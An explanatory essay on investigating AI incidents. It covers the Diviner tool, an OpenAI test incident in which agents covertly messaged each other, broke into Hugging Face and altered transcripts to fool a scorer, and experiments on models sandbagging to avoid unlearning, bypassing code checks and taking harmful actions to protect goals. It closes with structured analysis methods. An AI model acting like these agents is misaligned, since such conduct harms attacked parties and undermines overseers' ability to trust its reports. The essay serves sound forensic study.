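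An AI assistant can hide the difference between a failed search and one that found nothing if it reports "the search timed out" as "no evidence of subversion". To prevent this, Diviner uses ordinary program code, rather than the language model, to label each result as data, a valid empty result or a failure. The code also keeps failures out of the evidence for or against an explanation. The model can still run the wrong search or misread a valid result.

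Diviner also limits how past incidents influence a new one. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a full report on an old incident can bias an agent toward the previous cause. Diviner instead receives a short summary of the old symptoms, the cause and the evidence that distinguished it from other possible causes, and may use these only to suggest explanations and tests. Old reports also mislead readers about what responders knew during the incident, because they mix evidence available then with later conclusions.

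Even with these precautions, Diviner's findings still need checking. In incidents with a known outcome, it found the exact cause 45% of the time and at least pointed in a useful direction 60% of the time. It did worst with experimental rollouts, where it found the exact cause only 25% of the time. To do better, it needs a detailed record of who received the experimental version and when, so that it can tell a real cause from a coincidence.

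In a controlled comparison using Claude, adding Diviner's procedures and tools raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points, to 30%. They did not clearly improve how well the claims followed from the evidence, which is disappointing for a system built around rules of evidence. However, the version Meta uses scored 11 points higher than plain Claude on this measure. The comparison tested the procedures and tools together, so it can't show how much any one rule helped.

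In teams that had written their own diagnostic procedures for Diviner, incidents took about 52% less time to bring under control when staff used it. Incidents handled with and without Diviner may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't establish that Diviner caused the improvement.

Fast explanations can also mislead engineers. In a recent group of about 100 incidents, Diviner typically offered its first useful explanation after seven minutes, often before people could have formed a firm view of their own. A good early lead can save hours, but a bad one may be worse than none. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people keep investigating when a result is unresolved, while a plausible but unsupported result can divert them.

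### The Hugging Face break-in from both sides

Hugging Face had to explain an incident in July 2026 without knowing that another company's test had caused it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected a break-in by a large group of AI agents. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened.

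Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The company finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and kept the attackers' data and the credentials from leaving its systems.

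These refusals were obvious, so the company could work around them. A partial refusal would be more dangerous. If a filter blocks only the most alarming log entries and an assistant summarizes the rest, the incident will look milder than it was. An investigator should treat a refusal like a search that timed out, because neither is evidence about what the missing entries contain.

Hugging Face explicitly said it did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an openly available model without restrictions. Neither was right, because the agents were running OpenAI models in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Hugging Face had noticed that the software controlling the agents looked like a security research tool, which was a clue, but a criminal could have used such a tool too.

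OpenAI had more of the evidence but took longer to understand it. According to its technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the company's research network on June 27 and raised an alert. OpenAI staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using Artifactory, a store of software packages, as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

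The report doesn't give their reasons. Scanning a network is ordinary behavior in a hacking test, so the alert had an obvious harmless explanation. That explanation fit the messages between agents less well, since OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another.

Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and notified the software's developer. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. On July 8, agents built a new message board by writing messages in folder names, and on July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face.

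The repair was sensible for a security hole, but it left the agents' behavior unexplained. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it in June and an internal team had observed similar activity in May. This looks more like a failure to pass on information than like fixation, since people can't revise a frame based on evidence they never receive. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

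After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it on July 17 as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents again, and at first nothing linked the two incidents. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.

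That match alone might have had another explanation, because some Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the public internet, where anyone could have found them. But during its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Together, these details made it hard to believe there were two separate attackers.

The agents' purpose was harder to work out than their identity. METR concluded that they stole data related to the test mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, though an observer might assume they wanted the answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and had already worked out how to produce the required answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly.

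Because of that belief, some agents learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such changes, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents that explained themselves wanted to deceive the scorer, not human investigators, but the investigators had to read the same transcripts. Cloudflare's engineers could misread their logs, but they had no reason to think the faulty file had altered them.

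## Experiments that separate rival explanations

An investigator who can't fully trust a transcript can still change the model's situation and see what it does. This is the second step in *Model Incrimination*, after reading the chain of thought to form hypotheses.

Investigators mostly do the reading by hand. Researchers who used the method found AI summaries helpful but thought people learned more from reading complete runs themselves. Reading led them to suspect that DeepSeek R1 was hiding tampering to stay consistent with an earlier instance of itself, a motive few people would have listed as likely. The written reasoning may be unfaithful, but that matters less at this stage because a good hypothesis can come from an unreliable source. But if future models stop reasoning in readable text, investigators will lose their main source of unexpected ideas. Even a tool that correctly answered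 any yes-or-no question about a model would not replace it, because somebody would still have to think of the question.

Investigators usually start by making edits to see which features of the situation matter, then test predictions that follow from a particular motive. Tests that separate rival explanations are hard to design because an edit to a prompt seldom changes only what the investigator meant to change.

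### An edit that doesn't go far enough

In one experiment, researchers gave R1 ten easy arithmetic questions and a documentation file. According to the file, a model that scored above 50% would be trained to remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of being deployed. R1 sandbagged (deliberately did badly) in 60.5% of runs, although it could certainly do the arithmetic. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that the penalty applied to scores below 50%, R1 fell short in only 5 of 432 runs.

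R1's reasoning showed a lot of uncertainty about what the user wanted, and it sometimes took the file as an instruction to fail. Its sandbagging looks like self-protection, but it could also have been an attempt to comply. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum mathematical ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs.

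The transcripts suggested that this result, which implied that confusion explained less than half of the behavior, was an underestimate. R1 often acknowledged the new sentence but argued around it, giving more weight to the file. So the researchers tried to remove the source of the confusion more thoroughly. In one version, they cut a line about deployment from the prompt, marked the rule as a note for developers and made the file longer. In another, they moved the rule into a log of past changes, where an entry explained that it still applied but that the model wasn't supposed to see it. With these edits, sandbagging fell to 6.3%.

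Neither version told R1 to do its best, and in the second the threat was still in force and visible. A model that wanted to be deployed would have had the same reason to sandbag as before, so the result favors confusion as the explanation. It isn't conclusive, because an entry about hiding rules from the model might also make it suspect a trap.

It is risky to call an edit incomplete whenever it fails to produce the expected result. People raised this objection in the shutdown dispute, and it could apply here too, since some of R1's reasoning in the failed runs mentioned holding down its score in order to be deployed. The researchers' explanation was better than most because they pointed to a specific fault in the transcripts and used it to make a new prediction, which was correct.

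### The argument over o3

The same edits reduced sandbagging by OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, and the researchers wrote that confusion fully explained the behavior of both models. A researcher from an earlier study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected. That study had tested o3 on a version of this task while varying the consequence of a high score. o3 sandbagged when it stood to lose deployment or knowledge, but not when the file described one of several control consequences. If o3 had merely read the file as an instruction to fail, the consequence shouldn't have mattered.

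One of the researchers replied that the prompt began by saying the test would show whether the model could be deployed. Only a rule about deployment conflicted with that line, so o3 might have been confused in exactly the cases where it sandbagged. To separate the two explanations, the researcher suggested removing deployment from the prompt and varying the consequences again.

The critic already had data from prompts without the opening line. In those tests, o3 still sandbagged with many wordings of the prompt when it stood to lose deployment or knowledge, but it showed no statistically significant sandbagging with any control consequence. The researcher had already called such a result strong evidence and accepted that it answered the objection. By then, the researcher had also said that the original conclusion about o3 was too strongly worded.

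The critic claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences caused some of o3's sandbagging, and the two groups had used different versions of the documentation file. They still disagree about how much it means when an edit makes a behavior disappear. The critic shares Palisade's worry that for almost any behavior, someone can find an edit that removes it, which would leave "the model was confused" always available as an excuse. The researcher pointed out that they had designed their edits for R1 and applied them to o3 once, without looking for a version that worked. That is a fair defense against the charge of searching for a result, but the edits still missed something that a different experiment found. It also seems unwise to assume that an explanation that fits one model will fit another, even when both behave the same way in the same test.

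### Causes that hide behind other causes

An investigator can also wrongly dismiss a cause because another produces the same behavior. This happened in the funding-email experiment, where Kimi K2.5 often warned investors that a company's product was helping to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. When the researchers changed the country to Sweden, the warning rate fell only from 65% to 59%, a difference small enough to be chance.

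They then removed the main ethical and legal concerns and tested the country again, with and without a sentence noting that the company had told investors only that it provided "regional security services".

| Disclosure with the main concerns removed | Sentence about "regional security services" kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

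Compared with the 18% in the top left, changing the country alone made a difference of 5 points, and removing the sentence alone made almost none. An investigator who tested one change at a time would probably have ruled out both details. But making both changes cut disclosure to 3%, so with the sentence gone, the country made a difference of 16 points. Either detail seems to have been enough to prompt some warnings, which would explain why removing only one had little effect.

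The number of runs needed to test every combination of possible causes grows quickly. Five causes have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, which would take more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs each. Testing each suspected cause both in the original situation and with the strongest known causes removed takes fewer runs. This would have revealed the effect of the country, though it could miss causes that only matter in more complicated combinations.

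### An edit that adds a cause

Sometimes an edit also introduces a new influence on the model's behavior. When researchers presented the secret-number test as a casual game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated less. But it also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and made the effect of the casual framing look smaller than it was.

It is harder to tell whether poor judgment or cheating explains another result. Researchers asked the same model, Kimi, to improve a prompt that an older model, GPT-3.5, would use to solve math problems, and gave it sample problems for checking its work. Kimi often wrote solutions to the samples into the prompt, which would not help GPT-3.5 with any other problem. When the researchers made Kimi write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had shown poor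 judgment rather than cheated. But the model could also infer from the requirement that somebody cared about this shortcut and might read its notes, and a model that had been knowingly cheating might stop for that reason.

Even the form of the answer can affect whether a model chooses a harmful action. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes fictional scenarios in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from Alibaba, could protect a goal only by harming someone. The model chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to issue the action as a command to a software tool in the same scenarios. An engineer who tries to reproduce an agent's misbehavior by describing the situation in a chat window and asking what the model would do may therefore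 get a falsely reassuring answer.

An investigator can catch some of these problems by reading the model's reasoning again after each edit, to check whether the model understood the change as intended and whether any new idea has appeared. This is less useful when the model doesn't write about the new influence.

### What Kimi said and what the edits showed

In the funding-email experiment, Kimi K2.5's justifications for changing the email understated the role of ethics. For each motive, the table shows how often an AI judge found it in the justifications and the disclosure rate after the researchers edited the company's documents to weaken it.

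| Motive | Share of justifications that mentioned it | Disclosure after the edit (65% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | almost 100% | 54% |
| Complying with the law | about 97% | 56% |
| Ethics | 84% | 35% |

One reason for the mismatch may be that a mention shows only that a consideration came up. An explanation of a change to an email for investors would naturally mention protecting them, whether or not that concern determined the decision.

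The measured effects are also inexact, because each depends on how fully the edit removed the concern it targeted. The ethics edit changed the product to track vehicles instead of people. Human rights then disappeared from the justifications, but 26% still mentioned ethics, so the full effect of ethical concerns may be larger than 30 points. The legal edit is even less reliable. In a related scenario, where a government used the product to relocate people, a general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, but a version that cited particular laws cut it only to 46%. The researchers weren't sure why.

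Two further tests narrowed the explanation. Kimi still warned investors 57% of the time when told that disclosure would most likely ruin the company, which is evidence against a motive to protect the company. It disclosed in only 29% of emails to a reporter and 23% of emails to a regulator, far less than to investors or the company's board. This is evidence against a purely ethical motive, which should have made Kimi eager to tell people who could expose or stop the surveillance. The best description seems to be that unethical conduct gave Kimi something to disclose, and it disclosed mainly to people who could lose money by not knowing. Investigators could not have learned this from either the justifications or the ethics edit alone.

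### A confirmed prediction and an empty result

The researchers tested a motive more directly after Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut in a simple programming job. They asked it to set up an automatic check for a certain kind of error in a software library and then save its work. The library was already full of these errors, so the check blocked Kimi from saving its work. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

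If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there was less to fix. The rate did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation from the outside, but it never did.

The steady fall is good evidence against a simple misreading of the instructions, which shouldn't depend on the number of errors. It is weaker evidence against a more reasonable motive, because a conscientious programmer might also fix five errors without asking but decide that 500 were beyond the scope of a small job. The outside view is only modest evidence against this motive, because in the secret-number test the same model judged its own conduct quite differently when researchers presented it as someone else's.

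The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and only a broad review would catch the shortcut. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking one than after doing the job properly, but it did not.

This test found no sign that Kimi was misaligned, but that is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The model may have recognized the choice as a test, or not understood what the narrow review would miss. It may also have been willing to cut corners but not to hide that it had. *Model Incrimination* calls the finding an "absence-of-evidence case" and acknowledges that these possibilities limit confidence in it. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that they could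 easily be wrong.

A positive control, meaning a case where the investigator already knows the answer should be yes, could give such a result more weight. The researchers could have run the same test on a model secretly instructed to hide its shortcuts. If that model chose the narrow review, it would show that the test can detect concealment in at least one case. If it didn't, Kimi's failure to choose the narrow review would be very weak evidence that Kimi wasn't concealing anything.

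### A worked example

Likelihood ratios make it easier to compare evidence from a transcript with evidence from a test. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the engineer investigating the deleted monitoring code starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) that the agent acted deliberately. Her AI assistant finds three suspicious excerpts in the log, and she judges each to be 1.5 times as likely if the agent acted deliberately as if it was confused.

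If the excerpts are independent, she can multiply all three ratios:

1/4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.84, or a 46% chance

She then reads the log and discovers that all three excerpts refer to one fact. The agent had looked up who was responsible for the monitoring code, and it mentioned this twice more later on. The repetitions add nothing, so she should count the ratio once:

1/4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.38, or a 27% chance

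Next she removes the request to make the program faster and reruns the task. Before looking at the results, she decides that if the deletions stop, this will be five times likelier under confusion than under deliberate action. A confused agent would no longer have a reason to remove the code, while a subversive one might delete it anyway. The deletions stop, so she divides by five:

0.375 ÷ 5 = 0.075, or a 7% chance

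The test moved her estimate more than all three excerpts would have even if they had been independent. If she had counted the excerpts separately, she would have ended at 14%, twice what the evidence justified.

Her answer depends heavily on the likelihood ratio of five. If the new prompt also made the task look more like a test, a subversive agent might have behaved well for that reason. The result might then be only twice as likely under confusion as under subversion, and she should put the probability of subversion at 16% instead of 7%. She chose the ratio before seeing the result, which made it harder for her to adjust it to suit the explanation she preferred. Even a 7% chance of subversion may be too high to ignore if a subversive agent could do serious damage.

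### Controls and independent methods

In the funding-email experiment, the researchers first checked whether Kimi was responding to the surveillance. When they replaced it with ordinary business content, disclosure fell from 65% to zero, which ruled out a general tendency to add warnings to emails. The reversed rule in the math test similarly ruled out poor arithmetic.

Investigators also need controls for their own methods. One proposal is to prepare two transcripts that show the same bad act, only one of them deliberate. In a trial version, a model had to repay a friend. In the guilty case, it had secret instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. For the innocent case, the researchers let a model repay the friend normally, then changed the spelling throughout its transcript so that the payment appeared to go to the same wrong address. If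 an investigator blames both models or clears both, the method has failed to distinguish them. The researchers call the setup "hacky", but it provides a known answer to check against, which most published investigations lack.

Without one, investigators have to rely on agreement between independent experiments, and it can be hard to tell how independent they are. To find out why R1 hid the tampering, the researchers supplemented their edits with three other methods. They removed sentences about the earlier instance's identity. They had an AI judge rate whether R1's reasoning dwelt more on who had tampered with the test or on why. They also took two runs and regenerated them from just before and just after each sentence, 50 times each, to see which sentences shifted the outcome.

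All three methods pointed to the earlier instance, but they all relied on the written reasoning, so they could all be wrong if that reasoning misrepresented the cause. The edit that attributed the tampering to an employee didn't have this weakness, because the researchers measured only what R1 finally reported. The four results are therefore probably better counted as two kinds of evidence. Concealment also dropped considerably when the researchers removed the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the earlier instance's note, so what looks like R1's loyalty to its past self was partly a response to that appeal.

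Another way to check an explanation is to use it to predict behavior in situations that played no part in forming it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* measured how important Qwen considered each of 14 goals and how serious it considered each of 18 harms, without ever comparing a goal with a harm. These measurements alone accounted for more than half of the variation in how strongly the model leaned toward the harmful option in held-out conflicts. This is a strong result, and it also shows how much variation remains unexplained. The researchers who studied R1 had no such measure, and they said they would have had little confidence in predicting how another DeepSeek model, v3.2, would react to a new combination of culprit and motive.

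### Incidents that won't repeat

All these methods require running the model again. Investigators may lack the files or the model itself, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. If the agent used live websites, investigators can have another language model imitate the sites' responses, but errors in the imitation may change the agent's behavior or reveal that the situation is artificial.

Even when investigators preserve everything, a model can act differently on each run because its output is partly random. According to an earlier analysis of an autonomous agent, cited in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), this is a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. Reruns show how often a model takes an action in a given situation, but if different runs reach the same action by different routes, reruns can't show why the model took it on one particular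 occasion.

Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. If an agent deletes its monitoring code in 2% of runs, there is a 55% chance that 30 reruns will include no deletions. An engineer would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Thirty reruns without a deletion are therefore poor evidence that a bug in some other program caused the original one.

A low rate of harmful actions can also be mistaken for a high rate of refusal. In the most realistic version of the Qwen scenarios, the model had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox before it could act. It took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, compared with 45.3% when the prompt spelled out the facts and the harmful option. But 84% of the runs in the realistic version ended without the model settling the matter either way. When it did reach a decision, roughly one in six was harmful. An AI judge sorted the runs, and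 one of the researchers agreed with it in 25 of 30 cases, so these shares are approximate.

A rerun's starting point in the transcript also matters. In a simplified version of the Qwen test, the researchers inserted the model's answer to a two-way choice and then asked it to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. The researchers caution that this may not hold for agents working freely. If something similar happens in longer tasks, an engineer who restarts an agent just after it has decided to delete the code will learn little about why it decided to. She could restart from several earlier points to find where the behavior becomes likely. Halving the range each time would locate a single turning point in a transcript of 1,800 actions in about 11 rounds, but the change may be gradual and have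 no such point.

### Models that notice the test

Reruns are also less informative if the model can tell that it is in one, which is common in some models. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a company blog post based on 2,544 runs of Kimi K3, reports that the model mentioned the evaluation setup in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes referred to a grader that didn't exist.

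A test can still be valid if the model suspects that the situation is artificial. The model may not know what the researchers are looking for, in which case it has no obvious way to tailor its behavior. The funding-email researchers thought this was true of Kimi K2.5. It mentioned the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it disclosed at nearly the same rate in those runs as in the others.

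A commenter objected that the model might have suspected a test in every run and only sometimes written it down. The comparison would then be between two groups of suspicious runs, so it would naturally show no difference. One of the researchers conceded the point but noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen the same pattern when testing whether Kimi would resort to blackmail. Kimi mentioned a test in about 25% of those runs and behaved much the same whether or not it did.

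Another commenter suggested that mentions might even become more frequent as a test becomes more realistic, because a model could recognize a crude test without reasoning about it but would have to reason about a convincing one. If so, an investigator who improves her test and sees more mentions might wrongly conclude that she has made it worse, while one who sees no mentions might be using an obviously fake test.

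A better experiment would vary the clues that reveal the test and measure whether the model's behavior changes. But the investigator has to know what those clues are, and removing them may alter other things the model responds to. *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that if the model never mentions suspecting a test, there may be no edit that isolates the suspicion.

Anthropic admitted in September that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the cyberattacks by Claude models. It has since added tests for the same behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This exercise could show whether a new model stops when it runs out of legitimate options. But Anthropic has published detailed accounts of the cyberattacks, so a later model that has read them may stop because it recognizes the exercise.

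## Procedures that keep rival explanations under review

Even a well-designed experiment can't test an explanation that nobody is considering. Investigators may never think of the right explanation, or they may write it down early and then forget it. Some procedures meant to prevent this require people to list the alternatives and score them. Others bring in someone who disagrees or is new to the case, or control who sees a theory and when. Organizations adopted most of these procedures without testing them first, because they sounded sensible.

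### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from picking a favorite explanation and collecting support for it. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes how such techniques went from optional to standard training after the September 11 attacks and the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons. A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use them. The engineer investigating the deleted monitoring code could apply ACH's eight steps as follows.

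1. She lists every explanation she can think of, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. She lists the significant evidence.
3. She draws a matrix with explanations as columns and evidence as rows. In each cell she rates how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. She removes evidence that fits every explanation about equally well, such as the fact that the agent had permission to delete files.
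5. She adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. She checks whether the ranking would change if she had misread a few critical items.
7. She reports her conclusions.
8. She names future observations that would support or undermine them.

With invented ratings, her matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | The agent was confused | It wanted to escape oversight | It obeyed an instruction hidden in a file |
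|---|---|---|---|
| The user had asked for a faster program | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's reasoning calls the monitoring code unnecessary | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| The agent told the user about the deletion | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| It deleted the code again after the user told it not to | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| The surviving files contain no hidden instruction | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−2** | **−1** |

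The hidden-instruction explanation ranks first, although only one weak piece of evidence supports it. Mandel and colleagues criticize the scoring rule for this reason. They suspect that it comes from a misuse of philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can disprove a theory but never prove it. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But an engineer's evidence about a particular incident seldom disproves anything, so she needs to count what supports an explanation as well as what contradicts it.

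ACH also doesn't define "consistent", so one analyst may rate how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, while another rates how likely the explanation is given the evidence. It has no step for how common each cause is, so the totals would be the same even if the company almost never finds hidden instructions in its files.

The earlier steps are more useful. For example, filling in a row for Iraq's secretive purchase of aluminum tubes would have prompted American analysts to ask how well the secrecy fit the explanation that the tubes were for rockets.

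### What the trials of ACH found

The trial closest to frame fixation is one of the smallest. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*. (The study was republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author.) Half the participants used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Over four rounds, everyone read 60 pieces of evidence about three possible causes: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had set it off, or the gun captain had planted a device.

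The researchers arranged the evidence to mislead people at first. The first two rounds favored ramming and sabotage, and the last two undermined both explanations. The researchers judged that friction had the best support overall, but both groups finished most confident in ramming. Average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points out of 100 among ACH users and fell slightly among the others. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance.

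Participants mainly gave extra weight to evidence that supported what they already believed, and rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favor. ACH greatly reduced the overweighting among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts but made no difference to those who had. Each subgroup had only five to seven people, so neither result is secure.

In a later trial, 50 British intelligence analysts, most fairly new to the job, worked on a problem with a known answer. They had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were within it. A randomly chosen half had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the rest worked however they liked. Mandel and colleagues analyzed the probability judgments, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses”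 in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the probability given to each tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each fact was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

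The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but neither favors ACH. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points.

The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at recognizing which facts were useful. But among those analysts, the ones who did this best were hardly more accurate about the tribe than the others. The scoring step may have cancelled the benefit of the earlier steps.

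Few of the ACH users followed the method completely. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by contradictory evidence alone. Most also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better approach. Nine analysts' final conclusions didn't match their own matrices. In the other group, 16 analysts showed enough working for the same check, and all of their conclusions matched it.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with vaguer evidence, closer to what real investigators receive. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. ACH made people's judgments no more coherent. When participants judged the same case twice with the surface details switched, ACH users' probabilities differed by 22 points on average and everyone else's by 18, a gap of borderline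 statistical significance. ACH users also let worthless evidence influence them. A claim they considered only 50% likely to be true had about a third as much effect on their ratings as one they considered certain.

Karvetski and Mandel describe two further experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In one, Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In the other, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that ACH made probability judgments less coherent, and that its users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An engineer who enters three AI summaries of the same log as separate rows in an ACH matrix would be making the same mistake.

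Together, the trials are good evidence against relying on ACH's final ranking, but weaker evidence against writing down the alternatives. The tribe problem supplied every explanation in advance, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of ones they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with messy ones. That is plausible, but a matrix may be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember, and the tribe problem's 12 facts fit on one page.

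A simpler remedy worked better in the tribe experiment. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted judgments of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from combining two or three people's judgments. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme answers toward the middle. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the judgments came from analysts.

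### Structured techniques for AI systems

Giving these techniques to AI systems has had mixed results too. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to propose explanations for 988 unresolved situations, including software outages and industrial accidents. They rebuilt each situation from a finished report with the conclusions removed. In one version of the test, the models could choose from 12 analytic techniques, including ACH.

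Access to the techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by almost 60, on a scale where more than 360 points separated the best and worst models. Claude Opus 4.6, which lost the most, was one of the strongest models without the techniques. Across all the models, however, initial strength was a weak predictor of which ones would benefit. One problem was that the techniques could lead a model to narrow its list of candidate explanations.

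An AI judge rated how well grounded, varied and useful the explanations were, not whether they were true. The models also chose their own techniques, so the results don't isolate the effect of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). A company should test a technique on its own investigator agent using old incidents, because an improvement in one model is poor evidence that another will improve.

### Devil's advocates and premortems

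A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after 1973, and the unit still existed when Hamas attacked in 2023. An organization can listen to its official dissenter without changing course, though one case can't show that the idea is useless.

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more and better solutions after hearing someone who truly disagreed than after hearing an assigned devil's advocate. If that result carries over, a company should look for an employee who already doubts the leading explanation before it assigns a devil's advocate.

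An AI assistant can play devil's advocate in seconds, but it does so because it was told to. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, a chatbot that contradicted people did not clearly help them find the rule. An engineer may get more from asking the assistant for a test that her explanation could fail, because she can look at the result instead of judging how sincere or persuasive the assistant's objections are.

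In a premortem, which Gary Klein devised for project teams, everyone imagines that a plan has already failed and writes down why. An investigation team could imagine learning in six months that its explanation was wrong and list what it must have missed. The exercise takes less than an hour and lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as Jervis thinks the Iraq analysts were. But a drop in confidence doesn't show that the team will find the right explanation, and the experiment was about plans rather than diagnoses.

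### Fresh eyes in the control room

The best-known evidence for bringing in a newcomer is David Woods's 1984 analysis of 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear power plant control-room crews. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, even as contradictory evidence accumulated. Only people who came to the situation from outside noticed a misdiagnosis.

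Newcomers have an advantage because they see all the current evidence at once and don't have to admit a mistake. Joe, the student pilot, met odd towns and runways one at a time and explained each away, but a passenger who woke up halfway through the flight and saw them listed together might have concluded that Joe was lost.

Woods's result is striking, but his study was observational and did not randomly assign newcomers to crews. Newcomers may also have more evidence than the crew had when it made its diagnosis. They can lose their advantage if the team begins the briefing with "we think the agent was confused".

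A company can get a fresh review of an investigation at any time by starting a new AI session. The new instances of Mythos 5 that Anthropic used in its September assessment recognized far more signs of a real system than the original instance had, although they lacked some of its context. But a new session of the same model tends to miss the same things as the first, so it can't fully replace a person from another team.

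### Questioning a frame with "what if"

A person working alone can try to imitate a newcomer by asking how things might have been different. In *THE QUESTION OF QUESTIONING*, a dissertation built on the data/frame theory, Lehman (2024) starts from the idea that people must question a frame before they can change it. Lehman proposes that they do this through counterfactual thinking, or imagining alternatives to what happened.

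The dissertation's seven studies examine how well people question their frames without help, and three factors that might affect this: how ambiguous the situation is, how easily alternatives come to mind, and how easily people can imagine a detail being different, which psychologists call mutability. Lehman then tests three strategies based on mutability and applies one of them to academic hiring. The published abstract doesn't report whether the strategies worked, so for now they are unproven ideas to try.

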